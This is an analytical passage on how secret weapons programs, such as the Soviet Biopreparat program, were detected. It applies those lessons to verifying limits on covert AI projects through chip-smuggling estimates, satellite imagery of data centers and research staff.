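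The researchers needed addresses, a map and weather records, so an investigator could have done much the same work in 1979. But the convention gave nobody the right to visit the city. Even proof of the leak would have exposed only one military plant and left Biopreparat hidden. After the accident the government moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where Biopreparat had a plant.

### What Vladimir Pasechnik told Britain

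Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In October 1989 he defected to Britain while on a business trip to France. Unlike Chang Hsien-yi, who had reported to the CIA from inside Taiwan's nuclear program for years, he brought his information out all at once.

Pasechnik described a network of secret laboratories across the Soviet Union whose scientists were trying to make plague and other diseases resistant to antibiotics. Davis, who helped question him, said that British intelligence already knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail, especially about the weapons. Analysts had been debating whether the program was meant for the battlefield or a larger strategic purpose. Davis recalled that his heart sank when the first report showed that a large part of the program was strategic, including work on plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person.

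Pasechnik's defection mattered most because it made politicians willing to act. David Kelly (2002), a British microbiologist who took part in all the later inspections, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* that by the mid-1980s the American and British governments had an impressive amount of intelligence on the program. But it took Pasechnik's account to get senior policymakers' attention. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest.

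Soviet officials had been preparing for this. Hoffman (2010) published their internal papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In January 1990, the Foreign Ministry suggested that the government tell the West the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchange some information with the Americans. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the government had said before, and the Foreign Ministry backed down.

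The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, wrote to President Mikhail Gorbachev about the program. Hoffman calls the letter a very selective account and concludes that Soviet officials lied to each other as well as to the world. The program's managers also helped draft the official reply to the protest. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, delivered the reply to a deputy foreign minister, who told him that "none of what is written here is true".

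Leitenberg says the party's papers prove that Gorbachev knew the program was illegal and offensive. Hoffman is more cautious about what Gorbachev knew before Zaikov's letter, but Gorbachev cannot have been wholly ignorant after it. Yet when Margaret Thatcher challenged him in June 1990, he replied that there were facilities in this field "but not quite in this direction", according to slides from a talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

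American and British officials raised the matter up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. They did so privately because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while he was losing control at home. The British press first named Pasechnik in January 1993, in The Spectator (1993).

### The visits of January 1991

Gorbachev agreed to let an American and British team visit four Biopreparat institutes, all of which Pasechnik had known well. The two sides spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the Soviet hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

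Some of the most damaging evidence was probably already gone. The Soviet leadership had discussed destroying the stockpiles since November 1986, when talks on a chemical weapons treaty raised the prospect of foreign inspectors. That prospect led the authorities to remove weapon-filling machines and destroy stocks between 1989 and 1991, which eliminated some weapons but also evidence of the program. They kept the research going.

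The inspectors spent two weeks on the visits in January 1991. The table draws on Davis's and David Kelly's accounts.

| Institute | What the visitors saw or asked about | What their hosts told them |
|---|---|---|
| Obolensk, near Moscow | Plague laboratories and some aerosol test chambers | The rooms were closed for quarantine |
| Obolensk | Dents inside the steel door of an explosion chamber | Workmen had hammered the door to make it fit |
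| Koltsovo, in Siberia | A technician's admission that the institute was studying smallpox | Senior officials contradicted the technician |
| Leningrad | Enclosed milling machines | They were for grinding salt |
| Leningrad | Explosive test chambers | They were for agricultural projects |

At Obolensk, the hosts said the light in the steel chamber was broken. When a colleague handed Davis a small flashlight, a Soviet official seized it and would not let go for several minutes. Davis thought the official mistook it for a secret sampling device.

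The smallpox admission was serious because the Soviet Union was supposed to keep its samples of the virus in Moscow under an arrangement with the World Health Organization. Davis's group waited about an hour while their hosts made calls, presumably to ask how to answer.

The visitors left convinced that the program was offensive, but they had found no weapon or document that would prove it to an outsider. David Kelly says the visits, including later ones, confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites but never provided a "smoking gun". Almost everything the team saw could in principle have been used for vaccine research or defense. The visitors judged it suspicious largely because Pasechnik had told them what the rooms were for.

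### What Ken Alibek added, and what others dispute

Ken Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, moved to the United States in 1992. As first deputy director of Biopreparat and a former head of the Stepnogorsk plant, he knew more about the organization as a whole than Pasechnik did. He had also been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, so he could confirm that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors.

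In December 1991, Alibek joined a Soviet delegation to four American sites. The visitors found decaying bunkers, derelict filling lines and other remains of a program that President Nixon had ended in 1969. The Soviet side officially called these remains a mothballed capability. Alibek later said the trip convinced him that the Americans had no weapons program, and he left his post soon after it.

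Much of what Alibek said fits other evidence, but historians reject some of his best-known claims. He told PBS that the Soviet Union had missile warheads that could carry smallpox, plague and anthrax to major American cities. Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead. According to the University of Maryland slides, Alibek did not mention it when American officials first questioned him, and US intelligence does not believe it existed. Davis, however, spoke of the warheads as a real achievement. The known delivery systems were sprayers and small bombs for aircraft that could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so whether major American cities were a realistic target depends on whether the warheads existed.

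The slides also dismiss Alibek's suggestion in his memoir that Soviet troops spread tularemia, a bacterial disease, at Stalingrad in 1942. His claims that scientists had combined smallpox with other viruses remain uncertain. The program did try to insert genes from dangerous viruses into a harmless relative of smallpox, but Davis thought Alibek was describing work at the limit of what Soviet scientists could do.

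In *Biohazard*, Alibek put the stocks at hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox, but no outsider ever counted them. According to Leitenberg, the stocks in 1990 still consisted of older strains without genetic modification, although scientists had already tested newer ones.

### Why the trilateral inspections collapsed

In early 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program, and that April he ordered an end to it. But he kept the officials who had managed the program, even though they had advised him to continue it. Another defector from Pasechnik's former institute then reported that illegal work was still going on.

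Under American and British pressure, Russia signed a joint statement with the two governments in September 1992. The statement allowed visits to non-military biological sites at any time and promised access to military ones later. In 1993 and 1994, Western teams visited four non-military sites. They found signs of weapons work since 1975 at three of them, but the Russians used legal property boundaries to keep the teams out of adjoining buildings.

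The teams never reached the military laboratories. Russia insisted on settling detailed rules and definitions before any such visit, and its defense officials repeatedly reversed concessions its diplomats had made. Russia also demanded access to American military medical laboratories in other countries.

Letting each side inspect the other caused further trouble. When Russian inspectors chose two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before the company would let them in. David Kelly thinks the resulting anger in the American drug industry contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a proposed inspection system for the whole convention.

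Leitenberg blames Russia for wrecking the talks. David Kelly also criticizes Russia's secrecy, but he thinks all three governments lost the will to continue. Washington and London had other business with Yeltsin that seemed more urgent and easier to settle. Russia's foreign minister sent the last letter in April 1996, and the US secretary of state never answered it.

### How did tens of thousands of people keep the secret?

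Few workers knew exactly what the program was for. The KGB, the Soviet security service, kept two departments in each Biopreparat institute to control documents and communications. Managers used two levels of cover story, which they called "legends." The first described the institute as a civilian research center. Managers told employees who needed to know more that it was developing defenses against biological attack. Only those with a special clearance learned officially that the work was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance.

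Because knowledge was divided this way, the size of the workforce is a misleading guide to how likely a leak was. Suppose that each person who understood the program had a one in 10,000 chance each year of reaching a foreign government with useful evidence. If all 65,000 workers understood it, this would happen about every eight weeks. If only 500 did, it would happen about once in 20 years. The one in 10,000 chance is invented, but the Soviet program did last about 18 years from its expansion to Pasechnik's defection.

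Some people without the clearance must have suspected what the work was for. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, remarked that only someone very naive could have failed to understand it. But these people had no documents to support their suspicions, and many had reasons to stay quiet even if they were sure.

Some scientists in the program thought the work was justified. KGB officers told them that the United States was secretly doing the same, but never presented evidence. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* reported that the Biological Weapons Convention had taken effect but did not print the articles that defined what it banned. Biopreparat scientists have said that nobody told them about the convention. They had a motive to say so, but scientists at the military institutes admitted that they had known.

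The United States had encouraged this suspicion. From the mid-1960s, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research. After Nixon ended the program, they claimed through these agents that it was continuing in secret, and they stopped only in mid-1971. Leitenberg found no mention of this in the Soviet leadership's papers and does not think it influenced the decision to cheat. Even so, it was foolish to mislead the Soviet Union this way shortly before negotiating a ban with it.

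An employee who objected to the program had nowhere safe to report it. The Soviet Union had no independent courts or press, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate to contact. Giving the information to a foreign government was treason. Few weapons scientists traveled abroad, and the KGB could punish the relatives a defector left behind. Pasechnik escaped because his rank allowed him to travel abroad on business, and Alibek left only after the Soviet state had collapsed.

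A large workforce therefore does not guarantee that someone will talk soon. That depends more on how many people have convincing evidence, whether they think the work is wrong, and whether they can leave safely. A government that wants to cheat can influence all three. Defectors can also exaggerate, as some of Alibek's claims suggest, so their accounts need checking. Inspectors could check Pasechnik's account only because Gorbachev let them in.

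Outsiders still know much more about Biopreparat than about the military side of the program, because Pasechnik and Alibek both came from Biopreparat. Its managers did not have access to war plans, and no military officer who ran the program has publicly described its offensive purpose. Some former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that China was the target, but the scientists were guessing. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that Russia's military biological institutes were as secret as they had been in Soviet times.

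## How often, and how early, has detection worked?

The table compares thirteen secret programs. It leaves out the weapons that governments wrongly believed Iraq had in 2003. Confirmation means that at least one foreign government had firm evidence of the program, which often came years before public proof. Some dates are approximate.

| Program | Start | Tip-off | Confirmation | Years to tip-off / confirmation | Stage at confirmation |
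|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, reactor | 1958 | Employee of an American company, 1960 | Photographs and a visitor's report, 1960 | 2 / 2 | Reactor under construction |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1971 | Anthrax outbreak, 1979 | Defector, 1989 | 8 / 18 | Plants ready for mass production |
| South Korea, weapons program | Early 1970s | Talks with foreign suppliers, 1974 | US embassy assessment, 1974 | About 3 / 3 | No plant yet |
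| South Africa | 1974 | Satellite images of a test site, 1977 | Government announcement, 1993 | 3 / 19 | Six bombs, already dismantled |
| North Korea, plutonium | 1980 | US intelligence on reactor construction, 1982 | Inspectors' samples, 1992 | 2 / 12 | Plutonium separated, amount unknown |
| Libya | Early 1980s | Intelligence on the Khan network, 2000 | Seized cargo and Libya's admission, 2003 | Almost 20 / over 20 | Centrifuge parts, no working plant |
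| Iraq, calutrons | 1982 | Defector and overhead photographs, 1991 | Inspectors, 1991 | 9 / 9 | Eight of 70 machines installed at the main plant |
| South Korea, plutonium experiment | 1982 | Inspectors' samples, 1997 | Government disclosure, 2004 | 15 / 22 | Less than a gram |
| Taiwan, second attempt | 1980s | Agent inside the institute | The same agent, by 1988 | Unclear | Separation facility unfinished |
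| Iran, centrifuges | 1985 | Satellite images and purchases, about 2001 | Inspectors, 2003 | 16 / 18 | Pilot plant unfinished |
| North Korea, enrichment | About 2000 | Purchases, 2002 | North Korea showed the plant to a visitor, 2010 | 2 / 10 | 2,000 centrifuges |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | Contacts with North Korea, 2003 | Photographs from inside, 2007 | 2 / 6 | Reactor almost finished |
| Iran, Fordow | 2006 | Air-defense battery, 2006 | Intelligence, then inspectors, 2009 | Under 1 / 3 | No centrifuges installed |

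Excluding Taiwan, the median time to the tip-off is three years, and the median time to confirmation is eleven. In most cases someone had a clue fairly early, but governments then took years to establish what it meant.

The delay also depends on where the count starts. Iran's centrifuge work went unnoticed for about 16 years, but American analysts suspected Natanz about a year after construction began there. The reactors in Israel, North Korea and Syria also attracted attention within about two years. States have generally kept laboratories and workshops secret for much longer than big building sites, although Iraq hid the purpose of its large plant at Tarmiya until 1991.

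The IAEA's own work provided the tip-off in only one case, which involved less than a gram of plutonium. Baker looked at the four states where the agency investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities, and found that none of the investigations began through routine safeguards. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, they began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after a war.

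### Do intelligence agencies exaggerate or underestimate?

Researchers disagree about whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery studied American estimates of 16 countries believed to have sought nuclear weapons, from wartime Germany to Iraq in the 1990s. Montgomery found that the United States had overestimated nine of them, including Libya, Iran and North Korea, according to Koch's 2010 magazine article *Weapons grade*. An early version of the research, *Misunderestimation* (2006), called the record "uneven", with errors in both directions. Montgomery and Adam Mount published a later version in 2014.

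Montgomery thought many of the errors arose because existing policy distorted analysts' conclusions. American warnings about North Korea, for example, became more alarming as relations between the two countries worsened. He also argued that foreign assistance often helps weapons programs less than governments fear, because the parts supplied are so poor. Libya and Iraq both failed despite receiving plenty of assistance.

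His North Korean example is no longer a clear case of overestimation. In 2010 he doubted that the country had a developed enrichment program, but that November it revealed one. North Korea may have built its enrichment plant well after the warnings of 2002, so those warnings could still have been exaggerated.

In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science site, Alex Bollfrass reported nearly the opposite pattern. He compared how accurately American, British, and East and West German agencies had tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. By his count, American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European estimates were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

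Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 American intelligence assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Almost 80% of those that could be tested were correct. The agencies did badly in the late 1950s and much better in the 1960s, and Miller concludes that they learned from their early failures.

The researchers probably disagree partly because they counted different things. Montgomery judged countries suspected of seeking a bomb. A count of individual estimates can include many easy ones, such as correctly judging that a country has no weapons program, so an agency can be right 90% of the time and still be badly wrong about the few countries that matter most. The studies also cover different periods, and the exaggerated estimates of Iraq and Libya in the early 2000s came after the Cold War.

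Researchers also disagree about whether a civilian nuclear industry helps or hinders detection. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that it makes a parallel weapons program easier to discover, because reactors give spies and satellites something to watch, foreign purchases create openings for informants, and most reactors come with safeguards. Bollfrass agrees that stricter inspections improve intelligence, even when inspectors only check declared sites. But he found that agencies were more often wrong about countries that produced nuclear energy or relied heavily on imports. Both could be right, because a large civilian industry may attract attention and also make it harder to judge how far any weapons work has advanced.

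Hiding the whole nuclear effort, rather than also running a nuclear energy program, has brought no obvious advantage. Miller counts 17 nuclear weapons programs since 1954. Three of the eight in countries without a nuclear energy program produced a weapon, as did four of the nine in countries with one.

### Inspections before and after the reform

Baker notes that the IAEA missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria under the older safeguards agreements. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and South Korea's attempts to buy equipment abroad. The agreements worked better for declared material. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity from a safeguarded facility, although Iraq planned to.

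The Additional Protocol has had no known major failure, but it has hardly been tested. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret enrichment plant, reactor or reprocessing plant while the Protocol was in force. The nearest test is Iran, where inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites, at least some of which foreign governments had pointed them to. One success in one attempt is very little evidence, since a system that caught only 5% of violators would have the same record one time in twenty.

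The lack of other attempts might mean that the Additional Protocol deters cheating, or that governments planning to cheat don't accept it. Even where the Protocol applies, the IAEA can take years to conclude that a state has nothing undeclared. For 2021, it had not finished that evaluation for 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

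Other kinds of verification have had easier targets. A worldwide network of sensors built for the nuclear test ban detected all six of North Korea's known tests, but an underground explosion is far easier to notice from a distance than a hall of centrifuges. Russia had been developing a banned missile for about five years when the United States accused it of doing so. According to Baker, Russia needed about two more years to finish testing the missile, so the accusation probably came before the missile gave Russia a substantial advantage.

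### The programs missing from the record

Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (2017), counts 31 countries known to have at least explored nuclear weapons. Of these, 17 launched programs and 10 acquired weapons. The number of countries that explored them without being discovered is unknown.

Counting only known programs makes detection look more successful than it is. Suppose that states start 20 secret programs and outsiders discover 12. The true detection rate is 60%, but a historian who studies only the known programs will find a rate of 100%. The delays in the table are probably too short for the same reason, since the table can't include a program that began in 2005 but won't be discovered until 2040.

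Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful programs remain hidden. A bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, so most states that build one eventually reveal it. New leaders or changed interests can also lead governments to disclose old programs, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil and South Africa. These arguments are strongest for finished weapons, because a state that did a few years of research and then quietly stopped has little reason to disclose it.

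Voluntary disclosures provide a rough check, because they can reveal programs that outsiders had missed. Foreign governments had suspected South Africa since 1977, but it built and dismantled six bombs before they could establish that the bombs existed. South Korea's laser experiments and Syria's uranium store had also drawn outside attention before the two governments declared them. In these cases outsiders suspected something but often did not know how much there was. There are too few cases to calculate a detection rate, and governments may be more willing to admit what others already suspect.

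Kemp handled the selection problem better by starting with the programs themselves. According to MIT News, he studied the history of 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed their technical directors. Miller's summary of the result is that most countries that developed centrifuges without foreign help did so undetected. Not all of them wanted weapons, and foreign agencies may not have been looking very hard. Still, this sample depends less on successful detection than a list of exposed weapons programs does, and its results are much less encouraging.

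### How much do several channels add?

Suppose that four channels (satellites, trade records, spies and inspections) each have a 10% chance a year of exposing a program. If they work independently, the program stays hidden for a year only if all four fail:

chance of detection within n years = 1 − 0.9⁴ⁿ

Together, the channels have a 34% chance of detection in the first year and an 88% chance within five years, compared with 41% within five years for a single channel. The table shows what happens when the channels are less independent. All the numbers are invented.

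| Assumption | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| Four independent channels | 34% | 88% | 99% |
| Four channels, three of which depend on the same source | 19% | 65% | 88% |
| Four independent channels, with a 30% chance that none can see the program | 24% | 61% | 69% |
| Both problems | 13% | 46% | 61% |

In the third row, three of the channels succeed or fail together, so they count as one. This could happen if analysts searched satellite images and trade records only after the same informant had told them where to look. This seriously reduces the chance of detection, but the effect fades with time because each year brings new chances to detect the program.

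If there is a 30% chance that all four channels share a blind spot and will miss a particular kind of program however long they watch, the overall chance of detection can never exceed 70%. American analysts had such a blind spot in Iraq. A 1983 CIA report, quoted by Miller, found no identifiable weapons program there and judged that Iraq's chances of getting the bomb by the 1990s depended critically on buying a reactor abroad, but Iraq had begun working on enrichment the year before.

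The historical delays also suggest that blind spots matter. If every hidden program had a 50% chance of producing a tip-off in each three-year period, only one in 32 would last 15 years without one. Three of the twelve dated cases went that long without one: Libya's program, Iran's centrifuge work and South Korea's plutonium experiment. For most of that time, none of the three involved a large new plant that satellites could have spotted. However, the sample is small and the dates are rough.

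### Does new technology favor hiding or finding?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model how AI could affect the detection of secret nuclear weapons programs. They expect AI to help states design weapons and make parts with fewer experts and a smaller industrial base, but also to help inspectors analyze images and trade data. They score the two sets of technologies, starting at 20 for those that help a state build a bomb in secret and 50 for those that help others detect it.

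The concealment score grows smoothly toward a limit of 120, which represents physical constraints such as the need for uranium. The detection score rises only in occasional steps, because governments tend to upgrade detection after a crisis. The gap between the scores determines the chance of catching a secret program, which is close to 100% when detection is far ahead and falls to 10% when concealment is far ahead. The model also assumes that states attempt a secret program once every 20 years on average.

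The table gives the chance of at least one undetected program within ten years.

| How fast concealment technology initially doubles | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 years | 16% | Less than 1% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 33% | 32% |

If states also become more willing to try once concealment is clearly ahead, the risk in the fastest case rises to 76%, or 59% with the large upgrades. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection works well against moderate progress, but that very fast progress would call for limiting the technology itself or reducing states' desire for the bomb.

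Allison and Herzog present their model as a way to compare policies, and its numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts. The results depend almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. After that, the expected number of undetected attempts grows by about 0.045 a year (a 5% yearly chance of an attempt times a 90% chance of missing it). When concealment overtakes detection depends on starting scores and growth rates that Allison and Herzog chose as plausible. Their slowest case already looks dated, since it assumes that AI models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student.

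The assumed rate of attempts is also uncertain. Allison and Herzog compare it with four secret efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. They exclude Iraq and North Korea, whose programs began before 1991, and get about 0.06 attempts a year, close to their assumed 0.05. But Iran's centrifuge work began in 1985, so the same rule should exclude Iran too, leaving only Syria and a rate of about 0.03. The true rate could be higher, because the count leaves out any programs nobody discovered.

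Scholars also disagree about whether states could make good use of the new tools. Montgomery has argued that governments often struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programs. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is sold commercially and many countries already have people who know how to use it. That makes AI easier to obtain than centrifuges were, but a state would still need to acquire uranium, build a plant and keep its workers quiet.

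## Would a hidden AI project leave comparable traces?

A large hidden AI project would leave traces, as a secret reactor would. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of chips, megawatts of electricity and a building with enough cooling to remove the heat. But much of the research on better training methods needs only a few machines in an ordinary office, so it would be harder to detect, like biological weapons work. Neither kind of project would release a telltale substance like the krypton-85 or uranium dust that nuclear work can give off.

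### Few makers, millions of chips

Chips are easier to watch at the source than uranium because many countries can mine uranium, but only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander gives the examples of Nvidia and Huawei for design, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China for manufacturing.

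The chips are harder to control once they leave the factory, because they are small, companies have already bought millions of them, and nearly every buyer has a lawful use for them. In this way they resemble the aluminum parts that Khan's network ordered from a Malaysian workshop. But a customs officer who opens the box can recognize an AI chip much more easily than a centrifuge casing.

Even chip manufacturers don't always know who their customers are. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, describes how Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million of TSMC's advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a processor). The US government learned about the purchases only afterward.

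A state can also clear out chips more thoroughly than uranium. Inspectors found uranium particles at Iran's Turquzabad warehouse months after the containers had gone. A room that once held AI chips may keep its heavy wiring and cooling pipes, but it would contain no residue showing what the chips had computed. The computers' logs might show this, but operators can delete them, unlike the americium in a plutonium sample.

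### How many chips have smugglers taken into China?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smuggling that followed is the best evidence of how many controlled chips can escape tracking, but it is only a partial precedent for a covert AI project because many of the buyers probably wanted the chips for ordinary business.

In *Written Testimony* to the US House of Representatives in 2025, Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources had told him it had begun by early 2024. By mid-2024, journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, collected reports of methods much like those of the Khan network, including foreign shell companies and cargo labeled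 as tea or toys.

The public therefore learned of this chip trade sooner than it learned of most secret weapons programs, but the dealers made that easy by advertising, which a government hiding its own project would not do. They advertised because reselling the chips is legal inside China, and reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 of them.

Trade records help here, as they did with nuclear goods. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for C4ADS, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

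The total amount smuggled is much less certain. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip, and some newer chips count as more than two. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

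Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips had left the legal market. The first added up alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases made up almost 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Courts had not yet tested most of the allegations.

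The other large case resembles a nuclear material balance. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 unaccounted for have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. As with missing plutonium, the shortfall doesn't show where the chips went, and nobody has proved that they reached China.

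Epoch AI then adjusted the list for exaggerated reports and for smuggling that nobody noticed. Its central assumptions are that 80% of the reporting is accurate and that about 25% of diverted chips come to light. Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the rest went to China. That makes about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and:

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

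This rough estimate is close to the median of 530,000 from Epoch AI's simulation. But the 25% is a guess, based partly on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate is about 1.5 million if only 10% of diverted chips are discovered, and about 250,000 if 60% are.

The second method starts with sales inside China. Epoch AI estimated that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It multiplied these figures, added an allowance for sales that bypass dealers, and got a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

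The rough agreement between the two results is weaker support than it seems, because both rely on investigative journalism and share some cases. Epoch AI also averaged the two results, which narrowed the final range. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated the total at 452,000, but that estimate built on a CNAS model that Epoch AI also borrowed from.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a newer, higher figure. It reported in December that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the servers and cooling. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. This is within Epoch AI's range, although the figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

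Governments may still hesitate to treat such estimates as confirmation. The Chinese state-run Global Times reported that a White House economic adviser said on 29 November 2026 that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

American investigators have one tool that would have been useful against Khan. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that they have secretly put location trackers in some AI chip shipments. They use them only for cargo already under investigation, so the trackers can help confirm existing suspicions but rarely lead to new ones.

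Shipping records also miss compute that a project rents abroad and chips that a country makes itself. Epoch AI left rented compute out of its estimate because US rules generally allowed such rentals. The US government issued a rule aimed at this kind of remote access on 16 November 2026. Chips made at home, like home-built centrifuges, leave little trade to trace.

A fixed hoard of chips matters less as the world's AI computing capacity grows. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. If total capacity grows at the same pace, the hoard's share of it halves every nine months.

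### Power, heat and buildings

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so one figure can stand for both power and heat. The table uses 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and compares the result with the weapons plants described earlier.

| H100 chips | Power or heat | Weapons plant with a similar figure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 kilowatts | Less than half the electricity of a centrifuge plant making one significant quantity a year |
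| 200 | 0.3 megawatts | Centrifuge plant making ten significant quantities a year |
| 18,000 | 25 megawatts | Syria's reactor |
| 180,000 | 250 megawatts | Reactor making ten significant quantities of plutonium a year |

A covert project with 5,000 chips, near the lower end of what Baker and colleagues call large-scale, would need about 7 megawatts. That is about 25 times the power draw of the larger centrifuge plant but less than a third of the heat output of Syria's reactor. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the same amount of computing will need less power over time.

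Data centers that use much more power than this are hard to miss from above. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains that satellite images with half-meter resolution can show the main halls, substations, rows of backup generators and large fans on cooling towers. A series of images also shows how quickly a site is growing. The study looked closely at one data center in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that company announcements did not always match the activity on the ground.

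Satellite images cannot show the chips or anything else indoors. In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that it is difficult to determine from such images how many chips there are, what type they are and how much power they use. FAS accepts that the images cannot show the chips but maintains that they are good enough for broad estimates of capacity.

The guidance on recognizing data centers comes mostly from American sites whose owners had no reason to disguise them. Even these vary a lot in layout. Some get their power from a plant elsewhere, and in hot countries the substation may be indoors. A state that wants to hide a data center could also alter the building's outline, as Syria did with its secret nuclear reactor.

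Smaller data centers are also harder to spot. FAS concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 36,000 to 71,000 H100s, and warned that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centers. A violator could therefore use thousands of chips, perhaps tens of thousands, without creating the kind of site that FAS found easiest to recognize.

Baker and colleagues warned that identifying a data center would not reveal what it was used for. Satellite images of Soviet biological plants left the same uncertainty, but visitors to those plants could see test chambers and milling machines. In a data center, a forbidden training run and a lawful one can use identical racks.

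### Staff and money

People supplied the decisive evidence in several weapons cases, including Taiwan's second attempt and the Soviet biological program. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, compared with the roughly 65,000 people employed by the Soviet program alone. The AI researchers are easier to track because there are fewer of them, and many work for well-known companies.

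Scher also guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. The estimate applies mainly to companies and academics, since a government running a secret project would be unlikely to prosecute the people working on it.

The need for human researchers is shrinking too. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy, and they have no careers or consciences to make them defect as Vladimir Pasechnik did. At the invented defection rate used earlier for the Soviet program, replacing all but 50 of 500 knowledgeable people with AI systems would lengthen the average wait for a defector from about 20 years to 200.

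Automation could also help verifiers because, as Scher points out, constantly monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring people. But inspectors would need access to the systems, which they would not have in a project they had not found.

Money would be a weak clue. In one deal CNAS describes, a smuggler sold 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, 5,000 chips would cost $250 million, at most a twentieth of what Iraq may have spent on its nuclear program. A large country could pay for them from almost any research or defense budget.

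### Research on a handful of chips

Finding a better algorithm can take very little equipment. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett examined the innovations behind two leading AI models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. About half needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP of computation in total. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed could do that much computation in about four days.

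Few consumers own that much hardware, but a university department or a small company easily could. Scher calls such clusters "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

The result counts innovations without weighing their importance and covers only ideas that succeeded, so it does not mean that half of all AI progress could happen in a small hidden facility. Developers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at larger scale, so bigger tests are needed to find out which ones matter. Scher also cites research showing that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales. Experts disagree about how much a lack of compute would slow research.

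A small laboratory can alter a microbe for a biological weapon without attracting attention, but producing tons of it takes large fermenters, which are harder to hide. Similarly, an AI project needs a data center to train a full-sized model or run many copies of it.

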